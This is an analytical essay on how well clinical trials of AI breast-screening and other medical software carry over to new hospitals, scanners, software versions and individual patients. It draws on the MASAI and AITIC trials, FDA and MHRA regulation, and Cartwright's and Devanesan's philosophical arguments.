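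This reasoning assumes that the two sets of sites would have changed in the same way without AI, which may be false if managers start with the best-run sites. Randomising the order turns the design into a randomised trial of sites, known as a stepped-wedge trial, and every site still gets the tool eventually.

In any study design, researchers need to find out what happened to patients who didn't come back. Cancer and death registries can provide this information for whole populations at low cost. Kelly and colleagues found that local screening databases were missing some interval cancers, and had to use a national system to correct the numbers. More complete outcome data does not remove differences between the groups being compared.

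### What regulators require

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the route does not require prospective testing in people. A device with no equivalent can go through the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer has to show independently that it is safe and effective. RAPS (2025) reports that 877 of the 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by August 2024 used the 510(k) route and 22 used De Novo.

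Randomised trials are rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 368 had any details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Among devices whose method of data collection was stated, more than four fifths had been tested only on past data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 22.8% of devices.

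In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) extended the count to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, randomised or not, and three to a trial with a primary endpoint such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which wouldn't include trials that began after clearance. The true numbers are therefore probably higher, but even several times as many would be a small share of the devices.

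In the European Union, a manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published research, data from an equivalent device or new studies. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body checks the evidence before the product gets the CE mark that allows its sale. Neither EU nor British law generally requires a randomised trial for diagnostic software, and Britain also accepts CE-marked devices. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 AI products for analysing eye images on sale in Europe, Australia and America, and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 19% of them.

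Health services don't have to use a tool just because it is approved for sale. They can ask for more evidence first, as the NHS is doing with the EDITH trial.

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* summarises a proposal by Abulibdeh's team for stricter rules, including prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. A single minimum would suit some tools badly. For example, a breast screening trial with 1,000 women in each group would have about two interval cancers per group if they were as common as in MASAI, so it could establish almost nothing about them.

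### Whether such evidence can be enough

Eisemann and colleagues think it can, and they call for urgent efforts to bring AI into screening guidelines, based on cancers detected, recalls, biopsies and reading times. PRAIM also covered a wider range of radiologists and equipment than most trials. It involved 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, and it did not exclude inexperienced readers. Someone who worries that an opaque model depends on one kind of scanner might learn more from PRAIM than from a randomised trial at a single reading unit.

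Researchers can also do without randomisation when an effect is too large for bias to explain, as Williamson argued about the machine that oxygenates newborn babies' blood. The effects of AI are seldom so large. In PRAIM, the increase in detection was 8% in the raw data, about 23% after adjusting for the tags and 17.6% after also adjusting for the radiologists, so the adjustments were about as large as the effect.

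Randomised and non-randomised studies of CADe have had different results. In the 44 randomised trials reviewed in 2024, endoscopists found adenomas in about 8 more patients per 100 when they used CADe. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* pooled non-randomised studies (eight, with 9,782 patients, according to MDedge) and concluded that CADe did not improve detection in ordinary practice. But "lack of effectiveness" is too strong, because the studies' results varied a lot and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

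The disagreement has at least two possible explanations. Endoscopists may feel pressure in a trial to show that the software works, and may ignore it in ordinary practice, in which case the trials overstate what a hospital will gain. Alternatively, the patients examined with CADe in the other studies may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would hide a real benefit. The reviewers raised both possibilities but can't tell from their data which is correct.

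A randomised trial in ordinary practice could distinguish between these explanations. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes one at seven hospitals, which found almost no difference but was too imprecise to support the first explanation. It tested a single product on 497 patients. By a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 9 in the share of patients found to have an adenoma, so it is consistent with both the pooled trials and no effect.

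Researchers can randomise within routine care, so they don't have to choose between an artificial trial and realistic observation. PRAIM was close to this design. Vara's software assessed every woman's mammograms, including those in the control group, and the groups were defined by whether a radiologist saw the result. If the viewer had shown the result for a random half of the examinations, the study could have kept its 12 sites and 119 radiologists and would not have needed a statistical model of why radiologists chose to use AI.

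## Carrying trial results to other hospitals, scanners and populations

A trial result has external validity if it also holds for people, places or equipment outside the study. Randomisation can't ensure this, because it determines who gets which care within a trial, not which hospitals take part. Even if the PRAIM study had randomised its examinations, its result would have described women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. A hospital in Ohio would still need to know whether the result applied to its own patients.

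### "It works somewhere"

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that something works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish that something works somewhere.

Cartwright (2011) writes the outcome for each person as Y = a + bX + W, where X is 1 for people who get the intervention and 0 for the others, a is a starting level and W stands for other causes. An ideal trial measures the average of b. But b depends on what she calls the support team, the other factors the intervention needs to have any effect. If those factors are distributed differently in two populations, the average effects will be equal only by coincidence. She contrasts this with the charge of an electron, which one good experiment can establish for all electrons.

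Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank funded a similar project in Bangladesh. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in that project's areas as elsewhere in Bangladesh, although caregivers had learned some of the lessons. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meals, which went to someone else. Teaching mothers had worked in Tamil Nadu, where mothers controlled the food, but in Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law decided what children ate.

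The benefits of AI-supported screening depend on a clinic's staffing and IT systems. MASAI saved work by dropping the second reader for most women, but American clinics usually have only one reader, so the same rule would save them no reading work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a study in Aberdeen where an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and 29.1% of women's images never went to the AI. The software's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the remaining examinations. Doctors diagnosed 11 additional cancers with the AI's help, which is 1.0 per 1,000 women in the evaluation but only 0.6 per 1,000 of those who could have been in it.

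Wilde reports that two defenders of trials, Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers, argue that people should presume a systematic review of good trials in varied populations applies elsewhere unless doubters show otherwise. Cartwright replies that a presumption isn't evidence, and that a doctor who relies on one is betting. A hospital sometimes has to make that bet, but if Grote is right about how drugs and AI differ, it is less likely to succeed with AI than with drugs.

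### Reweighting the trial

Researchers can sometimes do better than presume. Suppose a trial measures the effect separately in several groups of patients, and a hospital knows how common each group is among its own patients. The predicted effect there is

Δ(new) = Σ Δ(g) × p(g),

where Δ(g) is the trial's effect in group g, p(g) is that group's share of the new population, and the sum runs over all the groups. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a general version and work out when it is correct.

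The hardest assumption to meet is that the groups account for every factor that both changes the effect and differs between the two populations. If the software helps less with dense breasts, and dense breasts are more common at the new hospital than among trial participants of the same age, grouping by age alone gives the wrong answer.

Every group in the new population must also have been in the trial. MASAI used one type of mammography machine, so it provides no result to put in the formula for a hospital with another type. Researchers must also record the same characteristics in both places. MASAI did not record ethnicity, so its results cannot be reweighted by ethnicity. The groups must be fixed before anyone uses the software. Women cannot be grouped by whether radiologists recalled them, for example, because the AI changes whom radiologists recall. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026),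 in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, add that the treatment must not have several versions. For AI, that means the hospital must use the same software, threshold and reading rules as the trial.

A hospital applying a trial's result to its own patients also has to choose between the absolute difference and the ratio. In AITIC, a Spanish study in which every examination was read both with and without the AI strategy, the AI strategy found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2%. A clinic that finds 4 cancers per 1,000 would expect to find 1.0 more per 1,000 if it used the absolute difference, but 0.6 more if it used the percentage increase.

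### AITIC by image type

The extra cancers detected in AITIC were found mainly with two-dimensional mammography (1.6 more per 1,000 women), and detection changed little with tomosynthesis. RT Medical, a medical software company, reports roughly 17,000 two-dimensional and 14,000 tomosynthesis examinations. If we treat the gain with tomosynthesis as zero, the formula predicts the following.

| Share of examinations using tomosynthesis | Calculation | Extra cancers found per 1,000 women |
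|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 × 1.6 + 0.00 × 0 | 1.6 |
| 45%, as in AITIC | 0.55 × 1.6 + 0.45 × 0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.20 × 1.6 + 0.80 × 0 | 0.3 |
| All | 0.00 × 1.6 + 1.00 × 0 | 0 |

The second row should match AITIC's overall gain of about 1.0, but it falls slightly short, which suggests that the gain with tomosynthesis was closer to 0.2 than to zero. With either value, a clinic that uses only tomosynthesis should expect almost none of the overall gain. It could still expect to save work, since *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports a 65.5% lower workload with tomosynthesis and 62.1% with two-dimensional images.

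That clinic would want to be sure that it wasn't detecting fewer cancers, and AITIC offers little assurance of this. In the whole study, about 70 cancers were found by only one of the two strategies. If these were divided between the image types in proportion to the number of examinations, the confidence interval for tomosynthesis would run from roughly 0.6 fewer cancers detected per 1,000 to 1.0 more.

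Image type may be the wrong way to group the women. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that reports effects by language skill, although the effect actually depends on age. Older people there happen to have better language skills. People in New York with the same skills may differ in age from those in Los Angeles, so the effects reported for each skill level would be wrong for them.

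Image type could be misleading in the same way. Suppose the AI helps inexperienced radiologists find 2 more cancers per 1,000 but doesn't help experienced ones find any more. If inexperienced radiologists read 80% of the two-dimensional images and none of the tomosynthesis, the AI would add 1.6 detected cancers per 1,000 with two-dimensional images and none with tomosynthesis, much as in AITIC. But a tomosynthesis clinic with inexperienced radiologists would find 2 more per 1,000. AITIC's results by image type can't show whether the difference comes from the radiologists' experience or from tomosynthesis itself.

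Other evidence suggests that image type is at most part of the explanation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists two non-randomised studies of AI-supported tomosynthesis reading, in which radiologists found 1.30 times as many cancers with AI (interval 0.95 to 1.79) and 1.65 times as many (1.06 to 2.58). *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites reader experiments in which AI's advantage over radiologists was larger with tomosynthesis (an AUC of 0.90 against 0.79) than with two-dimensional images (0.87 against 0.81). These findings are compatible with AITIC, which compared AI with two radiologists reading independently. A single reader probably misses more cancers, leaving more for the software to find. The prediction of almost no gain is therefore reasonable for a tomosynthesis clinic with two readers, but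 much less reasonable for a clinic with a single reader.

### Choosing groups for a model nobody can read

A radiologist would think to group results by readers' experience and the number of readers. But to choose groups for an opaque model, researchers also need to know which differences between images affect its output. Often they can't tell which features the model uses, so they don't know where a trial's result holds.

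The Toronto network that labelled every kidney as blocked shows that reasonable guesses about how to group patients can miss the difference that matters. Anyone reweighting a trial would have grouped the infants by age or by which kidney was affected, and no doctor would have thought to group them by file format.

Researchers also cannot group trial results by every factor at once. Five manufacturers, two image types, four levels of breast density and three levels of reader experience make 120 groups. AITIC had about 70 informative cancers, so most groups would contain one or none.

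Laboratory tests can reduce the number of factors by which researchers need to group results. If converting the files or simulating another scanner leaves the model's scores unchanged, there is less reason to group by file format or scanner. Researchers can run these tests without access to the network's reasoning, but they still have to think of each change to test. A readable model would make that easier, but they could still miss important changes, because much of the variation comes from the people and equipment around the model.

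### Mechanisms as a guide

EBM+ reviewers apply a causal claim to a new population only if the mechanism there is similar enough to the one in the study. Parkkinen and colleagues also require that no other mechanism counteract this one strongly enough to hide the effect.

Doctors do need such a check. The painkiller benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients. But Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that mechanisms are a reliable guide to whether trial results will carry over. People's knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete and often comes from laboratory conditions that don't hold in patients, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically.

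Their fourth problem is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism is similar in the new population, researchers must already know how it works there, in which case they could predict the effect without the original study.

Steel's own solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism at which the two populations are likely to differ, and mainly the late ones, because an early difference matters only if it changes something later. Howick and colleagues are not convinced, because an intervention can also act through a mechanism nobody suspected.

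Steel's idea suits screening software better than it suits most drugs, because the network can affect the woman only through the score and marks it gives the radiologist. A hospital can therefore check whether women with cancer get high scores as often as they did in the trial, and whether radiologists respond in the same way, without examining how the network works. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 38.9% of the women with the very highest scores. If radiologists at another hospital recalled 90% of such women, the software would be part of a different intervention from the one tested.

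This also avoids the circular reasoning, because the hospital would still need the trial to learn how many interval cancers to expect. But the software could flag the same share of cancers at both hospitals and still miss more of the aggressive ones at the second, so the hospital should also compare the types of cancer.

Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, take a position between the two camps. They argue that evidence of mechanisms is not indispensable, but can be trusted as a warning against extrapolating. That seems right for opaque models. Learning that a network relies on a scanner label is a good reason not to use it with another scanner. It is encouraging to learn that a network relies on the spiky edges of tumours, but it could still perform poorly at a hospital whose scanner blurs those edges.

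### What happened elsewhere

External validation means testing a model on patients from places that did not supply its training data. The best-known failure is the sepsis tool whose scores seemed to echo doctors' suspicions. Its maker, the American health records company Epic, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the tool raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who did. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool.

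Breast screening now has results from several countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes these results as ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the measured result was higher with AI.

| Country and use of AI | Cancers found, ratio | Women recalled, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: AI replaced one of two readers | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | Not reported |
| South Korea: AI supported a single reader | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.45) | Not reported |
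| Denmark: triage plus support for readers | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.85) |
| Spain, before AITIC: support for both readers | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.08) | 1.13 (1.02 to 1.26) |

All four estimates of detection are above 1, which is reassuring. But recalls fell by a fifth in Denmark and rose in Spain. Nobody can tell from the table whether this was due to the country, the product or the way it was used, because all three may vary at once. Each row is also an average over a whole study, so a hospital can't learn from it whether its make of scanner or the ethnicity of its patients matters.

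Agreement between places can also be misleading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that studies of AI triage hardly differed in cancer detection, with a pooled ratio of 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07). According to the reviewers, this is because researchers had set the threshold in each study to preserve that programme's past sensitivity. A hospital that installed the software with another programme's threshold therefore could not count on the same result. Where AI replaced a reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on the threshold and on how disagreements were settled.

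### Testing at every hospital

In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Their reasoning is close to Cartwright's. A model that has worked at two hospitals may not work at a third, because the third may differ from both.

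Unlike reweighting, local testing of an opaque model covers differences that nobody has thought of, as the silent trial in Toronto did.

Measuring sensitivity locally is difficult because it takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 60 women with cancer. At the rate in MASAI's double-reading group, that means screening about 9,000 women and waiting two years for the interval cancers. A small clinic could instead use stored images of its past cancers, if its equipment had not changed since they were taken. The clinic could find out much sooner whether the software was flagging too many women, as the London team did after two weeks.

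An ordinary clinic could not repeat MASAI's main comparison. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would expect about nine interval cancers annually under double reading, too few to detect even a large change. So although local validation can replace external validation as a test of accuracy, it cannot replace the randomised trial as a test of benefit. External validation is still useful for rejecting bad models early, so that a hundred hospitals don't each have to discover that a model relies on the same shortcut. Clinics with the same scanners, software and reading rules could pool their results, but they would first have to guess which of their other differences do not affect the model's output.

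## How long trial evidence lasts after software and patients change

MASAI's result may be out of date even for a hospital with the same scanners and reading rules. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021, but Gommers and colleagues published the primary result in January 2026, and by then the manufacturer was selling different software.

### One trial and three versions

MASAI tested Transpara 1.7.0. The FDA cleared version 1.7.2 in August 2022, while the trial was still enrolling women, and version 2.1.0 in November 2024, 14 months before the primary result. The latest clearance in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database, from August 2026, is still for 2.1.0. The 2.1 algorithm is also approved for sale in Europe, according to *Transpara Nets New FDA Clearance for Breast AI* (2024), a company news release in Applied Radiology. Individual hospitals may still run older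 versions.

Three tests compared these versions on stored images. The table gives the AUCs for two-dimensional mammograms. The figures for version 2.1.0 come from the FDA, and the others come from the consultancy Innolitics.

| Comparison | Stored examinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7.0 with its predecessor | 9,122 | AUC 0.949 against 0.929 |
| 1.7.2 with 1.7.0 | 10,690 | Non-inferior; AUC of 1.7.2 was 0.945 |
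| 2.1.0 with 1.7.2 | 10,207 | Superior; AUC of 2.1.0 was 0.960 |

Version 1.7.2 has a slightly lower AUC than 1.7.0 in the table, but ScreenPoint used a different set of images each time, so figures from different rows are not comparable.

These tests are good evidence that version 2.1.0 is at least as accurate as the version in the trial. But no radiologist took part in them, and a more accurate algorithm doesn't always help its users. A new version may also give a score of 10 to different women, which would change who gets a second reader. It is reasonable to expect 2.1.0 to do as well as 1.7.0 did, but nobody has shown that it keeps the interval cancer rate within MASAI's margin.

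ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) presents the MASAI trial to American clinics. It correctly names version 1.7.0 but does not mention that the company has since changed the algorithm, so a hospital could easily overlook the change.

### Software, equipment and feedback

Manufacturers usually change a model to improve it. Version 2.1.0 can compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones. At 97% specificity, this raised the software's sensitivity from 78.9% to 82.7% on two-dimensional images and from 67.1% to 74.9% on tomosynthesis. The comparison also makes the output depend on whether the clinic has usable old images, which did not affect the earlier version.

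A model can also start to behave differently even if nobody has changed it. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial AI on three years of stored mammograms from the British programme where the manufacturer's threshold flagged far too many women. Partway through that period, the programme upgraded the software on its mammography machines, and the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, and with those thresholds the AI flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

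Without a list of the features the AI used, nobody could have worked out beforehand whether the upgrade would matter. Hospitals also routinely upgrade such machines, and the people who do it may not know that an AI tool depends on the images. Kelly and colleagues' silent trial in London had a similar problem with thresholds set on old images.

Patients can change just as abruptly. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with an alert from Epic's sepsis tool rose from 9% to 21% at 24 American hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of these alerts were probably correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but staff had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient.

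A useful tool can also change the data it is later used on. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found extra cancers. The women were treated and will not have those tumours at their next screen, so the cancers left to find may be smaller or faster-growing. The software could then appear to be getting worse because it had helped radiologists find the earlier cancers.

Retraining a model on records from after it came into use can make it less accurate. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records from 130,000 intensive care admissions. In the simulation, doctors acted on a model's predictions and saved some of the patients it rated as likely to die. A model retrained on the new records then learned to underestimate the danger of those patients' symptoms. With sensitivity held at 90%, its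 specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining. The size of the fall depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on the predictions and how much their actions help. It is difficult to measure in a real hospital because researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same patients without the model.

### The size of a repeat trial

The obvious response is to run a new trial for each version. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one in MASAI, which was 1.55 against 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The usual formula for the number of women in each group is

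n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The square bracket measures how much chance affects the results, and the bottom line is the difference that researchers hope to detect. With MASAI's rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.001548 + 0.001757) / 0.00021² ≈ 588,000.

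The trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, or nearly 1.2 million in total. At MASAI's enrolment rate, recruitment would take about 19 years. Two versions of the same product would probably differ less than AI-supported and ordinary reading do, and detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many women.

Researchers could instead aim to show that the new version's interval cancer rate is no more than 20% higher than the old version's. If both versions had MASAI's rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women, the trial would need about 470 interval cancers in each group, and so about 300,000 women in each group. That is still nearly six times the size of each group in MASAI, and the company might replace the software before the trial ended.

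Platform trials can reduce the burden. Researchers keep one trial running, add new treatments as they appear, drop those that fail, and compare them all with a shared control group. Testing three versions of the software at the same time would take four groups, instead of the six needed for three separate trials. With 590,000 women in each group, that is over a million fewer women, but the trial would still need about 2.4 million. A platform would therefore be more practical for endpoints that researchers can measure quickly, such as recalls, with interval cancers pooled over many years. Researchers would also have to compare the women screened with each version to controls screened during the same period, or they might mistake a change in patients or scanners for an effect of the software.

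### Cheaper checks

Manufacturers mostly test a new version on stored images, as ScreenPoint did. They can run both versions on the same images, so a few thousand are enough for a precise comparison. But old images don't represent new scanners, and a developer who tries many candidate versions on one test set may pick one that does well on that set by chance. Using fresh images reduces both problems but makes results harder to compare over time.

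Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a regulator accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most 3 percentage points below its predecessor's. Four updates that each lose 2.5 points would all pass, but together they would lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%. ScreenPoint's tests suggest improvement, but a company that wants to rely on a trial should compare each new version with both the one in the trial and the last one sold.

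Once the software is in use, hospitals can look for drift with a control chart, a method factories use to monitor quality. Suppose a clinic screens 400 women a week and the software normally flags 10% of them. The expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. Staff plot the number each week and investigate if it is more than three standard deviations from 40, meaning below 22 or above 58. Chance would cause a false alarm about once in seven years. If a machine upgrade tripled the number of flagged women to about 120, staff would notice within a week.

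They would take much longer to notice missed cancers. The same clinic screens about 20,000 women a year, of whom perhaps 160 have cancer. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the software would flag about 112 of those cancers instead of 128. That drop is just over three standard deviations, so the clinic would need about a year of data to detect it, plus two more years for the interval cancers to appear. During that time, the software could flag the usual number of women while missing more of those with cancer.

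Regulators are still deciding how much monitoring to require. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, because it worries that they may do worse there than in the tests that supported authorisation. In Britain, Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, reports that a national commission recommended provisional approvals and mandatory monitoring. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). (The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK.)

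### Changes approved in advance

Normally, a company that makes a significant change to an approved device needs the regulator to review it again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, offers an alternative. When a company applies to sell an AI device, it can include a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new data or adding a new make of scanner
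- a protocol for making and testing each change, with the results that the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control those risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. It can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use or to make a change that fails the agreed tests. The guidance also recommends telling users what has changed and how the current version performs.

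The rules for comparing versions partly address accumulating losses. A manufacturer comparing a new device with one that has changed under an authorised plan must use the version from before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, manufacturers can compare new devices with that version instead. Transpara has no authorised plan, so its manufacturer has to apply again for significant changes.

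In the European Union, a company generally needs its certifying body to approve changes that could affect a device's safety or performance. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. Changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. That part of the Act does not yet apply to medical devices.

British law does not yet formally provide for these plans. Under the MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, companies must assess how significant each update is and consider whether to reapply for approval. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) describes draft regulations that would introduce the plans as an option. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gave June 2027 as the expected start date when the draft was published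 in May. The MHRA has already worked on such plans with companies in a programme covering seven AI products, according to its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). European decisions may continue to matter in Britain because the government plans to accept eligible CE-marked devices indefinitely without a further British review, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* reports.

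These plans make sense for a change such as adding a scanner, where the main question is whether the model stays accurate. They are less reassuring when a company retrains a network that did well in a trial. A plan can allow the company to sell the new network because it passed a test on stored images, even though nobody knows whether it would have the same effect on patients as the old one.

### When two versions are the same intervention

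For most drugs, regulators approve a generic copy as the same treatment, without repeating the original trials, if it contains the same active molecule and produces similar levels in the blood. Vaccines and antibodies are closer to software, because living cells make them and a new manufacturing process can alter them slightly. But chemists can still examine the product's structure and often know which parts of it matter.

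A network's weights don't identify an intervention as well as a molecule identifies a drug. Engineers can swap two units in a layer, together with their connections, and get a different list of weights that produces exactly the same outputs. Identical weights also don't guarantee the same intervention, as the machine upgrade in Britain showed. In a readable model, a larger weight on breast density would at least suggest which women's scores had changed, whereas every weight in an opaque network may change without anyone being able to say what that means for patients.

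Average accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose two versions read mammograms from 1,000 women with cancer.

| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 720 | 80 |
| Old version misses | 80 | 120 |

Both versions have a sensitivity of 80%, but they disagree about 160 women. If the 80 newly missed tumours are aggressive and the 80 newly flagged ones are slow-growing, patients will be worse off. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* when they trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

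A change should count as creating a new intervention only if it could affect patients. If two versions of Transpara gave every woman the same scores and marks, they would be the same intervention for the purpose of deciding whether trial evidence still applies, whatever had changed inside the network. London and McCradden's idea of an intervention ensemble, which includes the model, its threshold and its conditions of use, might seem to imply that any change creates a new intervention. Under that rule, almost no trial result would apply for long enough to be useful.

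Real versions will give different results for some women, and researchers could identify them by running version 2.1.0 on the stored images from MASAI's AI group. They would look for women whose scores or marks changed enough to affect how radiologists read their images. Suppose these women included 15 whose cancers radiologists had found at screening and 10 who later had interval cancers. If radiologists responded to unchanged outputs as before, the new version would have led to between 72 and 97 interval cancers instead of 82. The figure of 72 assumes that radiologists would have found all 10 cancers at screening. The figure of 97 assumes that they would have missed all 15 and that all 15 would have been diagnosed before the next screen.

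With 97, the confidence interval for the ratio would reach about 1.38, well above the margin of 1.20. The researchers could narrow the range by asking radiologists to read those 25 women's mammograms again with the new output, mixed with enough images from healthy women that the readers couldn't guess which were which. That would take weeks instead of years, and nobody would have to explain how either version of the software works.

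## What a trial result says about one patient

A successful trial gives a hospital good reason to adopt the tool if the hospital will use the same software version and reading rules with similar patients. But adoption is a policy for thousands of women, and a policy can do more good than harm even if many individual outputs are wrong. A radiologist still has to decide how much to believe one woman's score.

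### One score, several probabilities

In the interim analysis of MASAI by Lång and colleagues, radiologists found cancer in 72 per 1,000 women with a score of 10. A radiologist who knows only that a woman scored 10 should therefore think she probably doesn't have cancer, but the radiologist still has good reason to look carefully.

She usually knows more than that. The score is rounded from a continuous one, and the worklist flagged women whose continuous score was above 9.8 as "extra high risk". She also knows whether the image looked suspicious enough to recall the woman.

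| What is known about the woman | Women | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 7% |
| Score of 10, not flagged as extra high risk | 2,385 | 72 | 3% |
| Score of 10, flagged as extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 28% |
| Score of 10, recalled | 416 | 208 | 50% |
| Flagged as extra high risk, recalled | 189 | 136 | 72% |

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years. She may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of those groups has its own rate. All of these rates are correct, and she can belong to several of these groups at once. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing which one to use is the reference class problem.

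When one group lies inside another, as in the table, the smaller group is usually the better guide. The problem is harder when groups only overlap. A doctor may know how often a side effect occurs with each of two drugs, but not how often it occurs in people who take both. The effects might add up or cancel out, and the doctor can't tell which from the separate rates.

Comparing this patient only with women who resemble her would make the result more relevant to her, but each added characteristic shrinks the group, and a complete match would leave only her. In the interim analysis, 984 women in MASAI's AI group had a history of breast cancer. If they were as likely as other women to score 10, about 71 of them did. About 26 of those would be under 50, and probably fewer, since women with a history of cancer tend to be older.

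### Three explanations of the same average

An average can hide differences between groups of patients, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 women score 10, and of these, 72 have cancer and 200 have scars from earlier breast surgery. The table shows three ways the cancers might be distributed between women with and without scars.

| | Cancers among 200 women with scars | Cancers among 800 others | Total |
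|---|---|---|---|
| Scars make no difference | 14 (7%) | 58 (7%) | 72 |
| The software often gives harmless scars a high score | 4 (2%) | 68 (8.5%) | 72 |
| Women with scars have had cancer, and it often returns | 40 (20%) | 32 (4%) | 72 |

A trial that reported only the 72 would fit all three rows. Randomisation would keep the comparison fair in every case, but it wouldn't show which row was true. For a woman with a scar and a score of 10, the chance of cancer could be 2%, 7% or 20%.

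Reporting the subgroup separately would help if it were large enough. MASAI had about 71 women with a history of cancer and a score of 10. A cancer rate of 20% among them would mean about 14 cancers, which researchers would probably notice. A rate of 7% would mean about five cancers, and a rate of 2% would mean one or two, so a count of three would be unsurprising at either rate.

### Whether she has a probability of her own

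The group rates are probably not estimates of a true probability that the woman has cancer, because she either has a tumour on the day of the mammogram or does not. The 7% describes how much the radiologist can learn from the score. Devanesan points out that even for a future heart attack, a 3% rate might mean that 3% of people were certain to have one and the rest were certain not to.

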